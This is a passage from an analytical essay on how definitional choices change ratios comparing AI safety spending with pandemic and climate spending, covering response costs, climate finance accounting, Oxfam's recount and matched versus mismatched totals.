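Spending on preparedness and response in 2021 was 2.4 times its 2016 level, mainly because of Covid-19. Research funding rose even faster. Funders invested only $154 million in coronavirus research before the pandemic and more than $14 billion in 2020–2022, according to Devex's *The pipeline for pandemic products is bare. Here's why it matters*. Nine other priority pathogens have received $1.7 billion between them, so most of the increase paid for defences against a virus that was already spreading.

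Smaller outbreaks also raise spending. KFF's *The U.S. Government and Global Health Security* shows that American spending on health security abroad was usually $400–500 million a year before Covid-19, but reached $1.34 billion in 2015 after the Ebola outbreak in West Africa.

A ratio based on 2021 spending would make the world seem to take pandemics very seriously, even though much of the money went to responding to one it had failed to stop. AI has no comparable year because no AI disaster has led to emergency spending on this scale. If one did, counting the response as AI safety spending would make AI safety look well funded just after it had failed.

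Leaving out the response altogether goes a little too far, since some response spending is certain to recur. An analyst could instead spread it over the years between pandemics. Spending in 2021 and 2022 exceeded the 2016 level by $154 billion and $117 billion, or $271 billion in total. The OECD puts the chance of a pandemic like Covid-19 at 2–3% a year. The expected annual cost is therefore

0.02 × $271bn ≈ $5.4bn to 0.03 × $271bn ≈ $8.1bn

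which adds 4–6% to a baseline of $130 billion. This is a rough estimate. It leaves out 2020, most hospital treatment and support for businesses, and it treats all growth since 2016 as a response to Covid-19. But it is much closer to a typical year than a total that more than doubles.

Averaging over many years also works for research spending. Rich countries provided $71 billion for global health research in 2007–2023, and 33% of it went to emerging diseases, according to Devex's *90% of rich countries' global health R&D goes to domestic institutions*. That is about $1.4 billion a year for emerging diseases, including Covid-19.

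C should exclude lost output. The G20 High Level Independent Panel cites an estimate that future pandemics will cost the world over $700 billion a year on average. Like Jones's 4% of GDP, that figure measures damage rather than spending on prevention.

### Defence against AI-assisted biological weapons

The G20 High Level Independent Panel warns that AI, together with advances in making and editing DNA, has lowered the technical barriers to engineering pathogens. Money spent on reducing this danger could count as AI safety, pandemic prevention or both.

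A workable rule is to classify a safeguard by what it acts on. Safeguards that change what an AI system does or who can use it belong in S, while those that act on DNA, laboratories, pathogens or people's exposure to disease belong in C.

| Item | Side of the ratio |
|---|---|
| Filters that stop a chatbot from helping to make a pathogen | AI safety |
| Tests of whether a model helps novices make a virus | AI safety |
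| Checks on customers who order dangerous DNA sequences | Pandemics |
| Vaccines, masks and disease surveillance | Pandemics |
| AI tools that design vaccines or detect outbreaks | Pandemics |
| Research on how much AI adds to the biological threat | Split |

DNA checks count as pandemic spending even if a government pays for them because of AI, since they also stop people who don't use chatbots. AI tools for designing vaccines don't count as AI safety spending, because they use AI without making AI systems safer. For work that the rule can't place, the analyst should choose two weights, a for AI safety and b for pandemics, with a + b no greater than 1, so that no dollar counts twice.

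The rule matters most when both totals are narrow. Suppose a shared programme costs $50 million, other work on catastrophic outbreaks costs $100 million, and other AI safety grants total $230 million, as in the corrected count for 2024. The ratio of pandemic to AI safety spending is 0.36 if the programme counts as AI safety, 0.65 if it counts as pandemic prevention, and 0.54 if it counts as both. Adding the same $50 million to C would make no visible difference against $130 billion of preparedness.

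One objection is that chatbot filters help prevent pandemics. An estimate of what the world spends against engineered pathogens by every route should include them, and counting them in both the AI safety and pandemic totals does no harm if nobody divides one by the other. For a ratio, listing shared items on their own line helps because readers who disagree with the rule can move them.

A funder's label won't always show whether a grant is AI safety or pandemic spending. The OpenAI Foundation's planned "AI resilience" grants, for example, combine model safety with defences against biological attacks. Under this rule, the biological defences would count as pandemic spending unless they change how an AI system behaves or who can use it. No one could split the programme's spending this way until the foundation published the individual grants.

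## What counts as climate spending

Climate totals range as widely as pandemic totals. The largest comes from the Climate Policy Initiative, a research organisation that tracks climate finance, and most of it is investment that buyers and lenders expect to pay for itself. The organisation's latest annual survey, *Global Landscape of Climate Finance 2026* (Abraham, de Aragão Fernandes and colleagues, 2026), puts the world's climate finance at $2.008 trillion in 2024 and provisionally at $2.06 trillion in 2025. The $1.6 trillion that 80,000 Hours uses is close to the total for 2022.

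The 2024 climate figure is about 8,700 times the corrected $230 million of AI safety grants for that year, but little of the climate spending resembles those grants.

### What the $2 trillion buys

Energy systems received 48% of the money in 2024, transport 25%, and buildings and infrastructure 18%. Solar panels alone accounted for $567 billion. Banks and other commercial lenders provided $572 billion, and companies provided $327 billion. Households provided $333 billion, including $111 billion for battery-electric cars and $87 billion for small solar systems. All grants together came to $134 billion, less than 7% of the total.

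Many of these buyers may not have been thinking about the climate. Abraham and colleagues report that small-scale solar made up 86% of Pakistan's climate finance in 2024, and that families in developing countries often buy panels because the grid is unreliable and electricity is expensive. Big technology companies signed 43% of the world's contracts to buy clean power that year, partly to supply data centres for AI. A solar farm that powers a new data centre adds to climate finance even if total emissions don't fall, so AI's growth can raise C.

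Most of the $2 trillion therefore passes the effect test and fails the purpose test. Climate Policy Initiative's *Global Landscape of Climate Finance 2025* (2025), a guide to the survey's methods, notes that no universal definition of climate finance exists and explains the rules that the organisation applies:

- It counts commitments, because consistent data on payments are unavailable.
- It leaves out research and the building of factories, because the price of a finished wind farm already includes those costs.
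- It leaves out feed-in tariffs, the guaranteed prices that some governments offer for clean electricity, because they repay an investment it has already counted.
- It leaves out nuclear power, because people still dispute the risks and benefits.

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, has almost the same total for 2024, $2.031 trillion after removing fossil fuels. The totals are close mostly by chance. The IEA includes $388 billion for electricity grids, for which the Climate Policy Initiative counts only $1 billion, and $72 billion for nuclear and other clean power. The Climate Policy Initiative includes $64 billion for adaptation (helping people cope with a changed climate), which the IEA leaves out. The Climate Policy Initiative is also testing estimates for grids, metro systems and household adaptation that would raise its total to about $2.25 trillion. That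 increase of about $240 billion would be roughly a thousand times the AI safety grants for the same year.

### Pricing a wind farm

How much a clean-energy project adds to C depends on which of its costs the analyst counts. Suppose a wind farm costs $200 million to build and $40 million to run over its life, and the government gives its owner $30 million. A gas plant producing the same electricity would cost $80 million to build and $180 million to fuel and run. The running costs are present values, so they give less weight to money spent further in the future. Suppose also that AI safety spending is $10 million.

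| Method (invented figures) | Calculation | Amount counted | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full capital cost | $200m | $200m | 20 |
| Incremental capital cost | $200m − $80m | $120m | 12 |
| Incremental lifetime cost | $240m − $260m | −$20m | −2 |
| Subsidy cost | $30m | $30m | 3 |

Full capital cost measures how much money went into clean equipment. Incremental capital cost subtracts what the buyer would have spent on a gas plant anyway, but it ignores the fuel that a wind farm saves. Including fuel makes the wind farm cheaper than the gas plant, so its incremental cost is negative, which makes no sense as an amount of spending. An analyst could set the amount to zero, but then the wind farm would add nothing to climate spending because it costs less than the gas plant.

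The lifetime figure is also sensitive to interest rates. If higher rates cut the present value of running the gas plant to $150 million and of running the wind farm to $35 million, the incremental cost rises from −$20 million to $5 million, though neither plant has changed. Subsidy cost is easier to find in public accounts, but it measures what the government paid, which may be more or less than the project needed. In this example the wind farm was already the cheaper option, so the subsidy may have helped the owner with the high upfront cost, or the government may have set it before prices fell.

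Incremental costs are probably often negative. Abraham and colleagues cite estimates that electricity from large solar plants cost 41% less in 2024 than the cheapest fossil-fuel alternative. Such comparisons usually leave out backup power and grid connections, so solar could still raise the cost of the whole electricity system.

The published totals mix full and incremental costs. The Climate Policy Initiative counts electric cars and wind farms at full cost, but for new energy-efficient buildings it counts only the extra spending on efficiency. The IEA counts efficient vehicles at incremental cost. Its transport figure for 2024 is $312 billion and the Climate Policy Initiative's is $492 billion, but part of the gap exists because only the larger figure includes railways and other public transport.

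The effect on a single item can be much bigger. If electric cars cost 10% more than the petrol cars their buyers would otherwise have chosen, counting only the extra cost would reduce the $111 billion that households spent on electric cars to about $10 billion.

### Narrower totals

| What the total includes | Amount | Year |
|---|---|---|
| All climate finance | $2,008bn | 2024 |
| The part from public bodies | about $750bn | 2024 |
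| Finance from richer countries for poorer ones | $136.7bn | 2024 |
| The same finance after discounting loans and partly relevant projects | $32.5–44.5bn | 2024 |
| Philanthropy | $6–10bn | recent years |
| US federal programmes dedicated to climate change | about $0.7bn | 2017 |
| Work aimed at extreme warming | no reliable total | – |

The public total still contains a lot of ordinary investment, because $329 billion of it came from state-owned companies and financial institutions. Governments themselves provided $140 billion.

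Diplomats, however, usually use "climate finance" to mean the money that richer countries provide or attract for poorer ones. The OECD's *Developed countries exceed USD 100 billion climate finance goal* (2026) puts it at $136.7 billion in 2024, up from $115.9 billion in 2022. Free Malaysia Today's *Rich nations topped US$100bil climate finance goal again in 2023, 2024* (2026) reports that $101.6 billion of the 2024 figure was public and $30.5 billion private. The remaining $4.6 billion should be export credits, the only other component listed in the OECD's *Climate Finance Provided and Mobilised by Developed Countries in 2013-2024*.

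The OECD figure leaves out both what poorer countries spend on themselves and private investment that foreign public money did not help attract. The data for 2023 and 2024 are also less certain because OECD staff had to estimate one donor's direct contributions. Much of the finance in the OECD figure is already in the $2 trillion, so adding the two totals would double-count it.

Work on extreme warming is the natural counterpart to grants for catastrophic AI risk, but it is hard to separate from other climate work. Some projects clearly belong, such as research on the collapse of ice sheets or on feeding people after widespread crop failures. If they received 1% of climate philanthropy, which is only a guess, they would get $60–100 million a year. But cutting emissions also makes extreme warming less likely, so under the effect test, most of the $1.9 trillion that the world spent on reducing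 emissions should count in part. Ordinary pandemic spending does less against the worst pandemics than emissions cuts do against extreme warming, so an analyst who gives it a weight of 0.01 for its relevance to catastrophe should probably give wind farms a higher one.

### Dedicated climate programmes in the US budget

These surveys give no worldwide total for climate research, and the Climate Policy Initiative excludes research on new technologies. American federal accounts give a partial figure. In *Climate Change* (2018), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined the $13.2 billion of climate funding that the White House budget office had reported for 2017.

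The auditors read the budget documents of six agencies and sorted 533 programmes by how the agencies described them. Only 18 had climate change as their primary purpose, as a climate-modelling programme would, and they received about 6% of the agencies' reported climate funding. The rest went to programmes with several goals, such as nuclear energy research, which GAO gives as an example, or clean-energy technology meant to help rural economies.

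The six agencies had accounted for 89% of all reported climate funding in 2014. If their share was the same in 2017, the dedicated programmes received

$13.2bn × 0.89 × 0.06 ≈ $0.7bn

Much of the 18 programmes' spending was probably on research, because their managers coordinated their work through the US Global Change Research Program. All reported US climate funding was about 1,260 times the Centre for Effective Altruism's $10.5 million forecast for AI safety spending that year, while the dedicated part was about 67 times the forecast. The lower ratio applies the purpose test to both sides, but it still compares one government's climate spending with AI safety spending worldwide.

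GAO's finding doesn't show that agencies wasted or mislabelled the other 94%, since nuclear research, for example, can reduce emissions whatever its main aim. But GAO's count, like any count by declared purpose, depends on how the agencies word their descriptions. In a 2011 review, GAO found signs that agencies were interpreting the reporting rules inconsistently. The 2017 amounts are also proposed budgets, not payments.

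GAO also wanted the budget office to report on programmes such as disaster relief, because climate change will probably make them more expensive. Reporting on them would help Congress plan, but adding disaster relief to the climate total (C) would inflate it after every bad hurricane season, as emergency spending on Covid-19 inflated the pandemic total in 2021.

### Rio markers and Oxfam's recount

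Donor governments face the same mixed-purpose problem with aid. They label projects with Rio markers, an OECD system that scores each project separately for reducing emissions and for adapting to climate change. A score of 2 means the aim is a principal objective, 1 means it is significant but secondary, and 0 means the project doesn't target it.

GAO describes two projects by the US aid agency USAID that illustrate the difference, although USAID called them direct and indirect assistance. In the Philippines, USAID helped communities map hazards so that they could plan evacuations. In Guatemala, it helped farmers switch to more profitable crops that also tolerate drought. The first project would plausibly score 2 for adaptation and the second 1.

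A marker doesn't show how much of a project's cost to count as climate finance. Donors choose their own percentages, which range from 30% to 100% for a project that scores 1. Two countries could each spend $100 million on similar farming projects, and one could report $30 million of climate finance while the other reported $100 million. The percentage is an inclusion weight. Governments using the same labelling system choose weights that differ threefold, which suggests that AI funders wouldn't agree easily either.

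Kowalzig, Cherry-Virdee and colleagues (2026), in *Climate Finance Short-Changed, 2026 Update*, recounted the money for the charity Oxfam. For projects with one marker at 1 and the other at 0, they counted 30% in their low estimate and at most 50% in their high one. Projects with a marker at 2 got 85% in the low estimate and up to 100% in the high one. They then replaced the face value of each loan with its grant equivalent, the part that the lender in effect gives away:

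grant equivalent = loan × (1 − present value of expected repayments / loan)

A donor that counts generously could report all of a $100 million farming loan with a marker score of 1. The recount would include between $10.3 million (100 × 0.3 × 0.342) and $17.1 million (100 × 0.5 × 0.342), based on the 34.2% average grant element of loans that donor countries made on easier-than-market terms in 2024.

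Applying the method to everything donors reported for 2024 reduces the total from $136.7 billion to $32.5–44.5 billion, a cut of $92–104 billion, or roughly two thirds to three quarters. Loans account for most of the cut. Oxfam's *Rich countries exaggerating “true value” of climate finance by about $100 billion* reports that loans made up $69 billion of the $106 billion in public finance, and some carry market interest rates. Kowalzig and colleagues estimate that the World Bank's main lending arm can expect a small profit on its 2024 climate loans, after allowing for defaults. They also count private investment as zero, which removes another $30.5 billion. The discount for partly relevant projects matters less, and they don't apply it to development banks, which report climate components under a different system.

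An earlier recount by another aid charity, CARE's *Climate Finance Shadow Report 2025* (2025), gave a similar result. It estimates that the nearly $116 billion in climate finance reported for 2022 had a true value of $28–35 billion.

Oxfam campaigns for more grants, so it has a reason to prefer a method that counts loans for little. Kowalzig and colleagues accept that the official figures follow the rules governments agreed on. Their recount measures what rich countries gave up, not how much climate work took place. A $100 million loan at market rates may have a grant equivalent near zero, yet it can pay for a $100 million solar farm.

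Using Oxfam's figures instead of the OECD's lowers the ratio of climate finance to 2024 AI safety grants from about 590 to 140–190. AI safety grants are fairly comparable to Oxfam's grant equivalents. But an analyst who also counts investment in AI safety companies would have to apply Oxfam's rule to that investment too. The $150 million that investors put into the interpretability company Goodfire would then count as zero, because they hope to get it back.

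### Looking for an AI equivalent of clean-energy investment

The $2 trillion includes wind farms and electric cars, and discounting loans doesn't settle how to treat them. If they stay in C, S must include something similar for the definitions to match. There are at least three possible choices for what to include, and they give very different ratios.

The calculations below use the $2.06 trillion estimate of climate spending for 2025 and $1.2–1.85 billion of AI safety grants for 2026. Before adjustment, the climate figure is about 1,100–1,700 times the AI safety figure.

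| AI equivalent of clean-energy investment | What changes | R |
|---|---|---|
| Safer AI, at full cost | Add $71bn to S | about 28 |
| Safer AI, at incremental cost | Add $3.6bn to S and count a tenth of C | 38–43 |
| Capability spending forgone | Add $32bn to S under a hypothetical limit | about 60 |
| None | Count only philanthropy in C | 3–8 |

**The cost of building and running AI more safely.** A wind farm supplies electricity with less harm than a gas plant, so its AI counterpart might be a system that does useful work with less risk. An analyst counting the full cost of such systems would include everything a careful developer spends on its models. Anthropic and OpenAI might together spend about $71 billion on compute in 2026, assuming $21 billion for Anthropic and the $50 billion that OpenAI's president expected. Counting all of it would make AI safety look well funded, but the analyst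 would have to assume that these companies' models are the safe alternative. Engineers can measure the emissions a wind farm avoids, but nobody can yet measure how much catastrophic risk one company's model avoids compared with another's, and a more capable model may add to the risk.

Incremental cost is a better match. It would include safety research, filters and monitoring, but not the rest of the model. In Dean and Larsen's illustrative disclosure, safeguard classifiers use 4% of a company's compute. If both companies used that share, the classifiers would cost about $2.8 billion a year. Adding Anthropic's estimated $780 million of safety research compute brings the extra spending to $3.6 billion. Climate investment must also be counted at incremental cost. No worldwide figure exists, so the table uses a tenth of the full cost purely for illustration. Keeping climate at full cost would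 give a ratio of climate to AI safety spending of roughly 380–430 instead of about 40.

The baseline is harder to choose for AI. A power company can get a quote for a gas plant, but an AI company can only guess what a chatbot would cost without its safety work. The additional-funding rule requires the same guess. Under both that rule and incremental cost, measured spending also disappears when the work succeeds commercially. For example, the cost of solar power per unit of electricity fell by around 90% between 2010 and 2024, so a solar project that once needed extra money may now save money.

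Companies could reduce risk by doing less capability research, and an analyst might count the money they chose not to spend. In Dean and Larsen's example of a slowdown, capability research falls from 64% to 19% of compute. That is a drop of 45 percentage points, and 45% of $71 billion is $32 billion. But such limits are still proposals, so the amount to add for 2026 is zero and the ratio stays at 1,100–1,700.

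Even under a real limit, the comparison would be poor. The companies could use the same chips to serve customers, in which case nobody has spent $32 billion on safety. The climate counterpart is an oil field that a company leaves undeveloped, which climate finance totals don't include. According to the IEA, investment in fossil fuels was $1.2 trillion in 2024, and nobody knows how much higher it would have been without climate policy. If AI safety spending included money not spent, a consistent comparison would need an estimate of how much climate policy reduced fossil fuel investment.

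One argument for excluding clean-energy investment from C is that AI safety has no established equivalent. Clean energy replaces fossil fuels, the main source of the harm, and sells the same product. Excluding it leaves the money that people spend because they want to limit climate change. Philanthropy, at $6–10 billion, is the closest match to AI safety grants, and counting only that reduces the ratio from more than a thousand to between 3 and 8. Government grants would be harder to add because many of them help pay for clean energy.

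The objection to leaving out clean-energy investment is that it excludes most of the spending that is cutting emissions. Campaigners and researchers helped bring about the policies that made solar power cheap, and a total that includes their salaries but not the panels leaves out the result of their work. Counting incremental cost would handle this better if the data existed for both sides of the comparison. Until then, excluding clean-energy investment seems the most defensible choice for a ratio of deliberate effort, because it doesn't require an analyst to make up an AI counterpart to the wind power industry.

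## How the choices combine to change the ratio

Even after an analyst decides what to count as climate spending, the choice of AI total can change the ratio by another factor of 40. Using one narrow and one broad total for each field gives eight possible ratios, ranging from about 1,400 to less than 0.002.

The narrow AI total here is $1.5 billion, near the middle of the $1.2–1.85 billion of grants for 2026. The broad total adds:

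- $51.3 billion for AI cybersecurity products
- $3.6 billion for Anthropic's safety research compute and for filters at Anthropic and OpenAI
- $2.8 billion for mixed-purpose research, which gives the two companies' capability research a weight of one sixteenth
- $2 billion for trust and safety at TikTok
- $0.5 billion for complying with California's rules on privacy and automated decisions
- $0.15 billion for AI ethics and present-day harms

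With the grants, that comes to about $62 billion. Several of the items are little better than guesses, so $60 billion is precise enough.

For pandemics, the narrow total is $0.1 billion, the upper limit for spending on the most promising work against worst-case outbreaks. The broad total is $130 billion, the amount spent on disease outbreaks in 2024. For climate, the narrow total is $8 billion of philanthropy and the broad total is $2,060 billion of climate finance. All six totals exclude general hospital budgets.

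| Spending on the other risk | Narrow AI count, $1.5bn | Broad AI count, $60bn |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemics, narrow, $0.1bn | **0.07 (matched)** | 0.0017 |
| Pandemics, broad, $130bn | 87 | **2.2 (matched)** |
| Climate, narrow, $8bn | **5.3 (matched)** | 0.13 |
| Climate, broad, $2,060bn | 1,370 | **34 (matched)** |

The ratios range from 0.0017 to 1,370. The highest ratio is 52,000 times the lowest for pandemics and about 10,000 times the lowest for climate. The matched ratios vary much less, by a factor of 33 for pandemics and about 6 for climate. Using either $1.2 billion or $1.85 billion for the AI grants would change the ratios in the narrow column by a quarter at most.

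Two of the matches are rough, because the narrow pandemic total excludes the less promising work and most climate philanthropy doesn't aim specifically at catastrophic warming.

### Measuring the choices in powers of ten

Logarithms make it easier to see how much each definition contributes, because they turn division into subtraction:

log R = log C − log S

In base 10, a ratio of 1,000 has a logarithm of 3, a ratio of 1 has a logarithm of 0, and a ratio of 0.1 has a logarithm of −1. Each increase of 1 in the logarithm means the ratio is ten times larger.

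| Change of definition | Calculation | Effect on log R |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemics, narrow to broad | log (130 / 0.1) | +3.11 |
| Climate, narrow to broad | log (2,060 / 8) | +2.41 |
| AI safety, narrow to broad | log (60 / 1.5) | −1.60 |

The highest and lowest pandemic ratios are 4.7 powers of ten apart. The definition of pandemic spending accounts for 3.1 of these and the definition of AI safety spending for 1.6. In the climate comparison, the definition of climate spending accounts for 2.4 and the definition of AI safety spending again for 1.6. The choice of pandemic or climate total therefore changes the ratio more than the choice of AI safety total, even though AI safety is the field without an agreed definition.

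Matching the breadth of the definitions helps because the two changes partly cancel. Broadening the climate total raises log R by 2.41, and broadening the AI total lowers it by 1.60. An analyst who does both raises log R by 0.81, which multiplies R by about 6. The changes would cancel completely only if broadening multiplied both totals by the same factor.

### Changing one choice at a time

Ranking the individual choices requires a mid-range starting point, such as the $100 billion for climate and $10 billion for catastrophic pandemics in the summary chart from 80,000 Hours. Dividing these by $1.5 billion of AI grants gives baseline ratios of 67 for climate and 6.7 for pandemics. Each row below changes one choice and keeps the rest of the baseline.

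| Choice | New total | Change in log R | Effect on R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count only the most promising pandemic work | C = $0.1bn | −2.00 | ÷ 100 |
| Add AI cybersecurity products | S = $52.8bn | −1.55 | ÷ 35 |
| Count all climate finance | C = $2,060bn | +1.31 | × 21 |
| Add the OpenAI Foundation's whole $25bn pledge | S = $26.5bn | −1.25 | ÷ 18 |
| Use McAleese's original AI count for 2024 | S = $0.11bn | +1.13 | × 13 |
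| Count all spending on outbreaks | C = $130bn | +1.11 | × 13 |
| Count only climate philanthropy | C = $8bn | −1.10 | ÷ 12.5 |
| Add company filters and safety research | S = $5.1bn | −0.53 | ÷ 3.4 |
| Add a sixteenth of capability research | S = $4.3bn | −0.46 | ÷ 2.9 |
| Add TikTok's trust and safety budget | S = $3.5bn | −0.37 | ÷ 2.3 |
| Count Coefficient Giving's payments, not its commitments | S = $1.0bn | +0.17 | × 1.5 |
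| Add Californian compliance costs | S = $2.0bn | −0.12 | ÷ 1.3 |
| Remove grants that may appear twice | S = $1.25bn | +0.08 | × 1.2 |
| Add AI ethics | S = $1.65bn | −0.04 | ÷ 1.1 |

Counting a whole pledge as one year's spending and using a 2024 figure for AI safety in 2026 are simple mistakes, but they account for two of the seven largest effects. Each changes the ratio more than any reasonable decision about company research, ethics or duplicate grants. Whether to count AI ethics has the smallest effect of the seven, although much of the writing on what "safety" means is about that question.

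The effects of the AI items on R can't be added up in powers of ten, because the items add to S in dollars and each one's effect depends on what S already includes. TikTok's $2 billion more than doubles a total of $1.5 billion, but adds only 4% to a total that already includes cybersecurity. Adding all six of the table's additions (leaving out the pledge) to S lowers R by a factor of 41, whereas multiplying their separate effects would give a factor of nearly 1,200.

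### When the choices go together

Changing one definition at a time from the baseline also gives misleading results, because people don't choose their definitions independently. For climate, the ratios range from 1.7 (using the full broad AI count) to 1,370 (counting all climate finance), which a reader could easily take as the full extent of disagreement.

Someone comparing climate and AI safety spending will usually find a finance tracker's total for climate, which includes spending on solar panels, and a list of grants for AI safety. For 2024, those figures were $2,008 billion and $111.2 million, a ratio of about 18,000. That is thirteen times the highest ratio from changing one choice at a time, and the person has reached it without being dishonest. An AI company that wanted to look responsible could instead compare climate philanthropy with the broad count of AI safety spending and report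 a ratio of 0.13.

There is a standard formula for how the pairing matters:

Var(log R) = Var(log C) + Var(log S) − 2 Cov(log C, log S)

Var is the variance, which measures how spread out a set of values is. Cov is the covariance, which is positive if people who use a high C also tend to use a high S, and negative if they tend to use a low S.

Suppose half of all writers use the narrow climate total and half use the broad one, and that half use the narrow AI total and half the broad one. The standard deviation of their ratios then depends on which AI total each writer pairs with which climate total.

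| How writers pair the totals | Spread in powers of ten | As a factor |
|---|---|---|
| Broad with broad, narrow with narrow | 0.40 | 2.5 |
| At random | 1.45 | 28 |
| Broad with narrow, narrow with broad | 2.01 | about 100 |

Every row uses the same four totals. A chart that varies one input at a time can't show how the two sides of the ratio vary together, so it exaggerates the disagreement among people who apply the same definition to both sides and understates it among people who don't. A few complete ratios, each calculated with one rule for both sides, are more informative than an error bar on each total.

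### Ord's comparison with ice cream

One of the best-known spending comparisons comes from *The Precipice* (2020), by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. According to AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance of existential catastrophe within 100 years* (2020), Ord observed that humanity spends more on ice cream than on preventing catastrophes that could wipe it out or permanently destroy its potential.

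Ice cream gets more money than disaster prevention only if prevention is counted narrowly. The narrow totals for AI and pandemics, plus a guess of $80 million for work on extreme warming, come to about $1.7 billion a year. If people buy $80 billion of ice cream a year, an assumed round number, ice cream gets nearly 50 times as much. Nuclear and asteroid risks belong in the total too. *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?* gives $150 million for NASA's programme on near-Earth objects in 2019 and, in 2023 dollars, $7.17 billion for American efforts to reduce nuclear threats in 2008. With both included, ice cream still gets about nine times as much. With the broad totals for AI, pandemics and climate, preventing disasters gets 28 times as much as ice cream.

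Ord's claim therefore holds for the kind of spending he had in mind. No choice of definitions could make the comparison exact, though, because risk reduction is harder to define than ice cream sales.

Ord also estimated that the world spent $10–50 million on reducing AI risk in 2020. NASA's asteroid programme alone, at $150 million, was then 3–15 times as large. That $150 million is a tenth of $1.5 billion in AI grants, so the earlier comparison is now reversed.

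*Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020) repeats another comparison from the book, that the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, has four employees and a smaller budget than an average McDonald's. These figures cover only the treaty's office, which is a tiny part of C, so they don't show whether the world spends little on pandemics.

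### Two tables from 80,000 Hours

80,000 Hours has published two sets of figures across problems, about nine years apart. The earlier set is in *The case for reducing existential risks* (2017).

| | 2017 | Current guide |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | over $300bn, all climate finance | $100bn, government and grants |
| Extreme pandemics | $1bn, targeted work | $10bn, upper estimate |
| AI safety | $10m | $1bn, upper estimate |
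| Climate ÷ AI | over 30,000 | 100 |
| Pandemics ÷ AI | 100 | 10 |

According to its notes, the 2017 article took its climate total from the Climate Policy Initiative's estimate of $391 billion for 2014, which included private investment. The AI total was $9 million, rounded up, and covered research and action on developing machine intelligence safely. The ratio of 30,000 therefore compared a broad climate count with a narrow AI count, and the two counts were three years apart.

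The Climate Policy Initiative's total for climate finance rose about fivefold over the period, but the newer of the two climate figures is two thirds lower than the older one because 80,000 Hours dropped private finance. This makes the newer comparison fairer, but it means the two figures don't show how climate spending changed. Under the 2017 definitions, updated spending figures give a ratio of 1,370, which is lower than in 2017 because AI safety grants grew about 150-fold and climate finance much less. With matched definitions, the current ratio is 5.3 or 34, depending on which definitions are used.

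The change in the pandemic ratio is even more misleading. In 2017, 80,000 Hours estimated pandemic spending at $10 billion or more under a fairly broad definition and $1 billion under a narrower one, and it put the narrower figure in its table. The current guide uses $10 billion. If the 2017 table had done the same, the ratio would have been 1,000 instead of 100, and it would since have fallen a hundredfold instead of tenfold.

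The current chart still has one mismatch, because 80,000 Hours weighted pandemic spending by its relevance to the worst outbreaks but didn't weight climate spending by its relevance to extreme warming. 80,000 Hours finds it hard to avoid concluding that catastrophic pandemics are at least five times more neglected than climate change, however the two are compared. But without any weighting, the world spent about $130 billion on outbreaks in 2024, mostly from governments, which almost equals the $140 billion of climate finance that governments provided. Philanthropic spending does support the claim, with $6–10 billion for climate and $1 billion for pandemics.

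Benjamin Todd, the guide's author, has also published much of the same text as *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem*, so the two versions count as a single estimate.

### "Thousands to one"

The most often repeated comparison is between spending on AI safety and spending on AI development. The ratio has grown a great deal, partly because the definitions changed.

A 2017 comment on *Couldn't the money spent on AI safety research be better spend on, say, AI research?* estimated that AI research received roughly 100 times as much funding as AI safety research, which at least compares research with research. Hilton's *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe* later compared around $50 million spent on reducing the worst AI risks in 2020 with billions of dollars spent on making AI more capable, which implies a ratio of at least 40.

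*The AI Belief-Consistency Letter* uses a ratio of 1,000 between capabilities and AI safety spending. It puts safety spending at $0.1 billion, which implies about $100 billion for capabilities.

The highest ratio is 10,000 to 1. EA Crux Project's *Safety Research & Resources*, a wiki page, attributes it to the computer scientist Stuart Russell, although a wiki is weak evidence of what Russell said or meant. The page also lists figures that produce the same ratio: more than $100 billion that companies spend on building advanced AI, and about $10 million of public-sector safety research. The $100 billion covers everything from chips to data centres, while the $10 million excludes safety research by companies and charities. The page's own estimate for all safety research is $250–400 million, which would give a ratio of between 250 and 400 to 1. The $10 million also looks wrong as a public total,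 since the page lists a $100 million British programme and a $50 million Canadian one.

A matched calculation could compare the computing power one company uses for safety research with what it uses for other research. In one week of July 2026, Anthropic used about 6% of its research compute for safety, so other research used about 16 times as much. If anything, the true ratio is lower, because Anthropic counts safety work strictly.

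For AI as a whole, 80,000 Hours puts investment in more powerful AI at hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Dividing any amount below $1 trillion by $1.5 billion of grants gives a ratio under 700 to 1, and reaching even 1,000 to 1 would take $1.5 trillion. Bengio and colleagues also mention hundreds of billions for data centres, but those sums were announced rather than paid in a single year, and data centres serve customers as well as researchers. With the broad AI safety count of $60 billion, $300 billion of investment would give a ratio of 5 to 1.

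"Thousands to one" is out of date even under the definitions most favourable to it. It was easier to defend in 2024, when company spending of $111 billion would have been 1,000 times McAleese's total.

### The gap between actual and modelled spending

Some writers divide a calculated ideal by what the world spends now. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude) uses the ideal from Jones's *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, which is $290 billion to $1.5 trillion a year for the United States. That is roughly 3,000 to 15,000 times actual spending of a little over $100 million. DT Next expresses the lower end as a percentage, putting actual spending at 0.03% of what Jones's model could justify.

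Both use McAleese's count for 2024. Replacing it with $1.5 billion, with Jones's model unchanged, reduces the ratio to between about 190 and 1,000. The claim of "more than 3 OOMs" then no longer holds, though the gap is still more than two orders of magnitude. The calculation also divides ideal spending for the United States alone by actual spending worldwide, so counting only American spending would widen the gap again.

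### Which conclusions hold and which reverse

Development gets more money than safety under every pairing above. The ratio ranges from 5 to 1 with the broad safety count to several hundred to 1 with the narrow one. AI safety spending has also grown relative to both climate and pandemic spending since 2017, whether the analyst counts grants alone or adds company spending, since the narrow total alone has grown about 150-fold.

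Climate gets more than AI safety in both matched cells and in the baseline. AI safety gets more if the analyst compares climate philanthropy with the broad AI count, but that comparison is hard to justify. More seriously, the result also reverses if the narrow climate total includes only work aimed at extreme warming. If that work gets $80 million a year, which is a guess, AI safety gets nearly 20 times as much. We can therefore safely conclude that the world spends more on climate change than on AI safety, but not that it spends more on preventing climate catastrophe than on preventing AI catastrophe.

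Whether pandemics get more money than AI safety depends on the definition, even when both fields are defined equally broadly or narrowly. The broad counts put pandemics ahead by 2.2 to 1, while the narrow ones put AI safety ahead by 15 to 1. Counting only philanthropy, with $1 billion for pandemics, gives a pandemic-to-AI-safety ratio of 0.67. Adding the $835 million that the United States proposed for dedicated biodefence programmes in 2014 raises the ratio to 1.2, which puts pandemics ahead.

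## Which definition suits which argument

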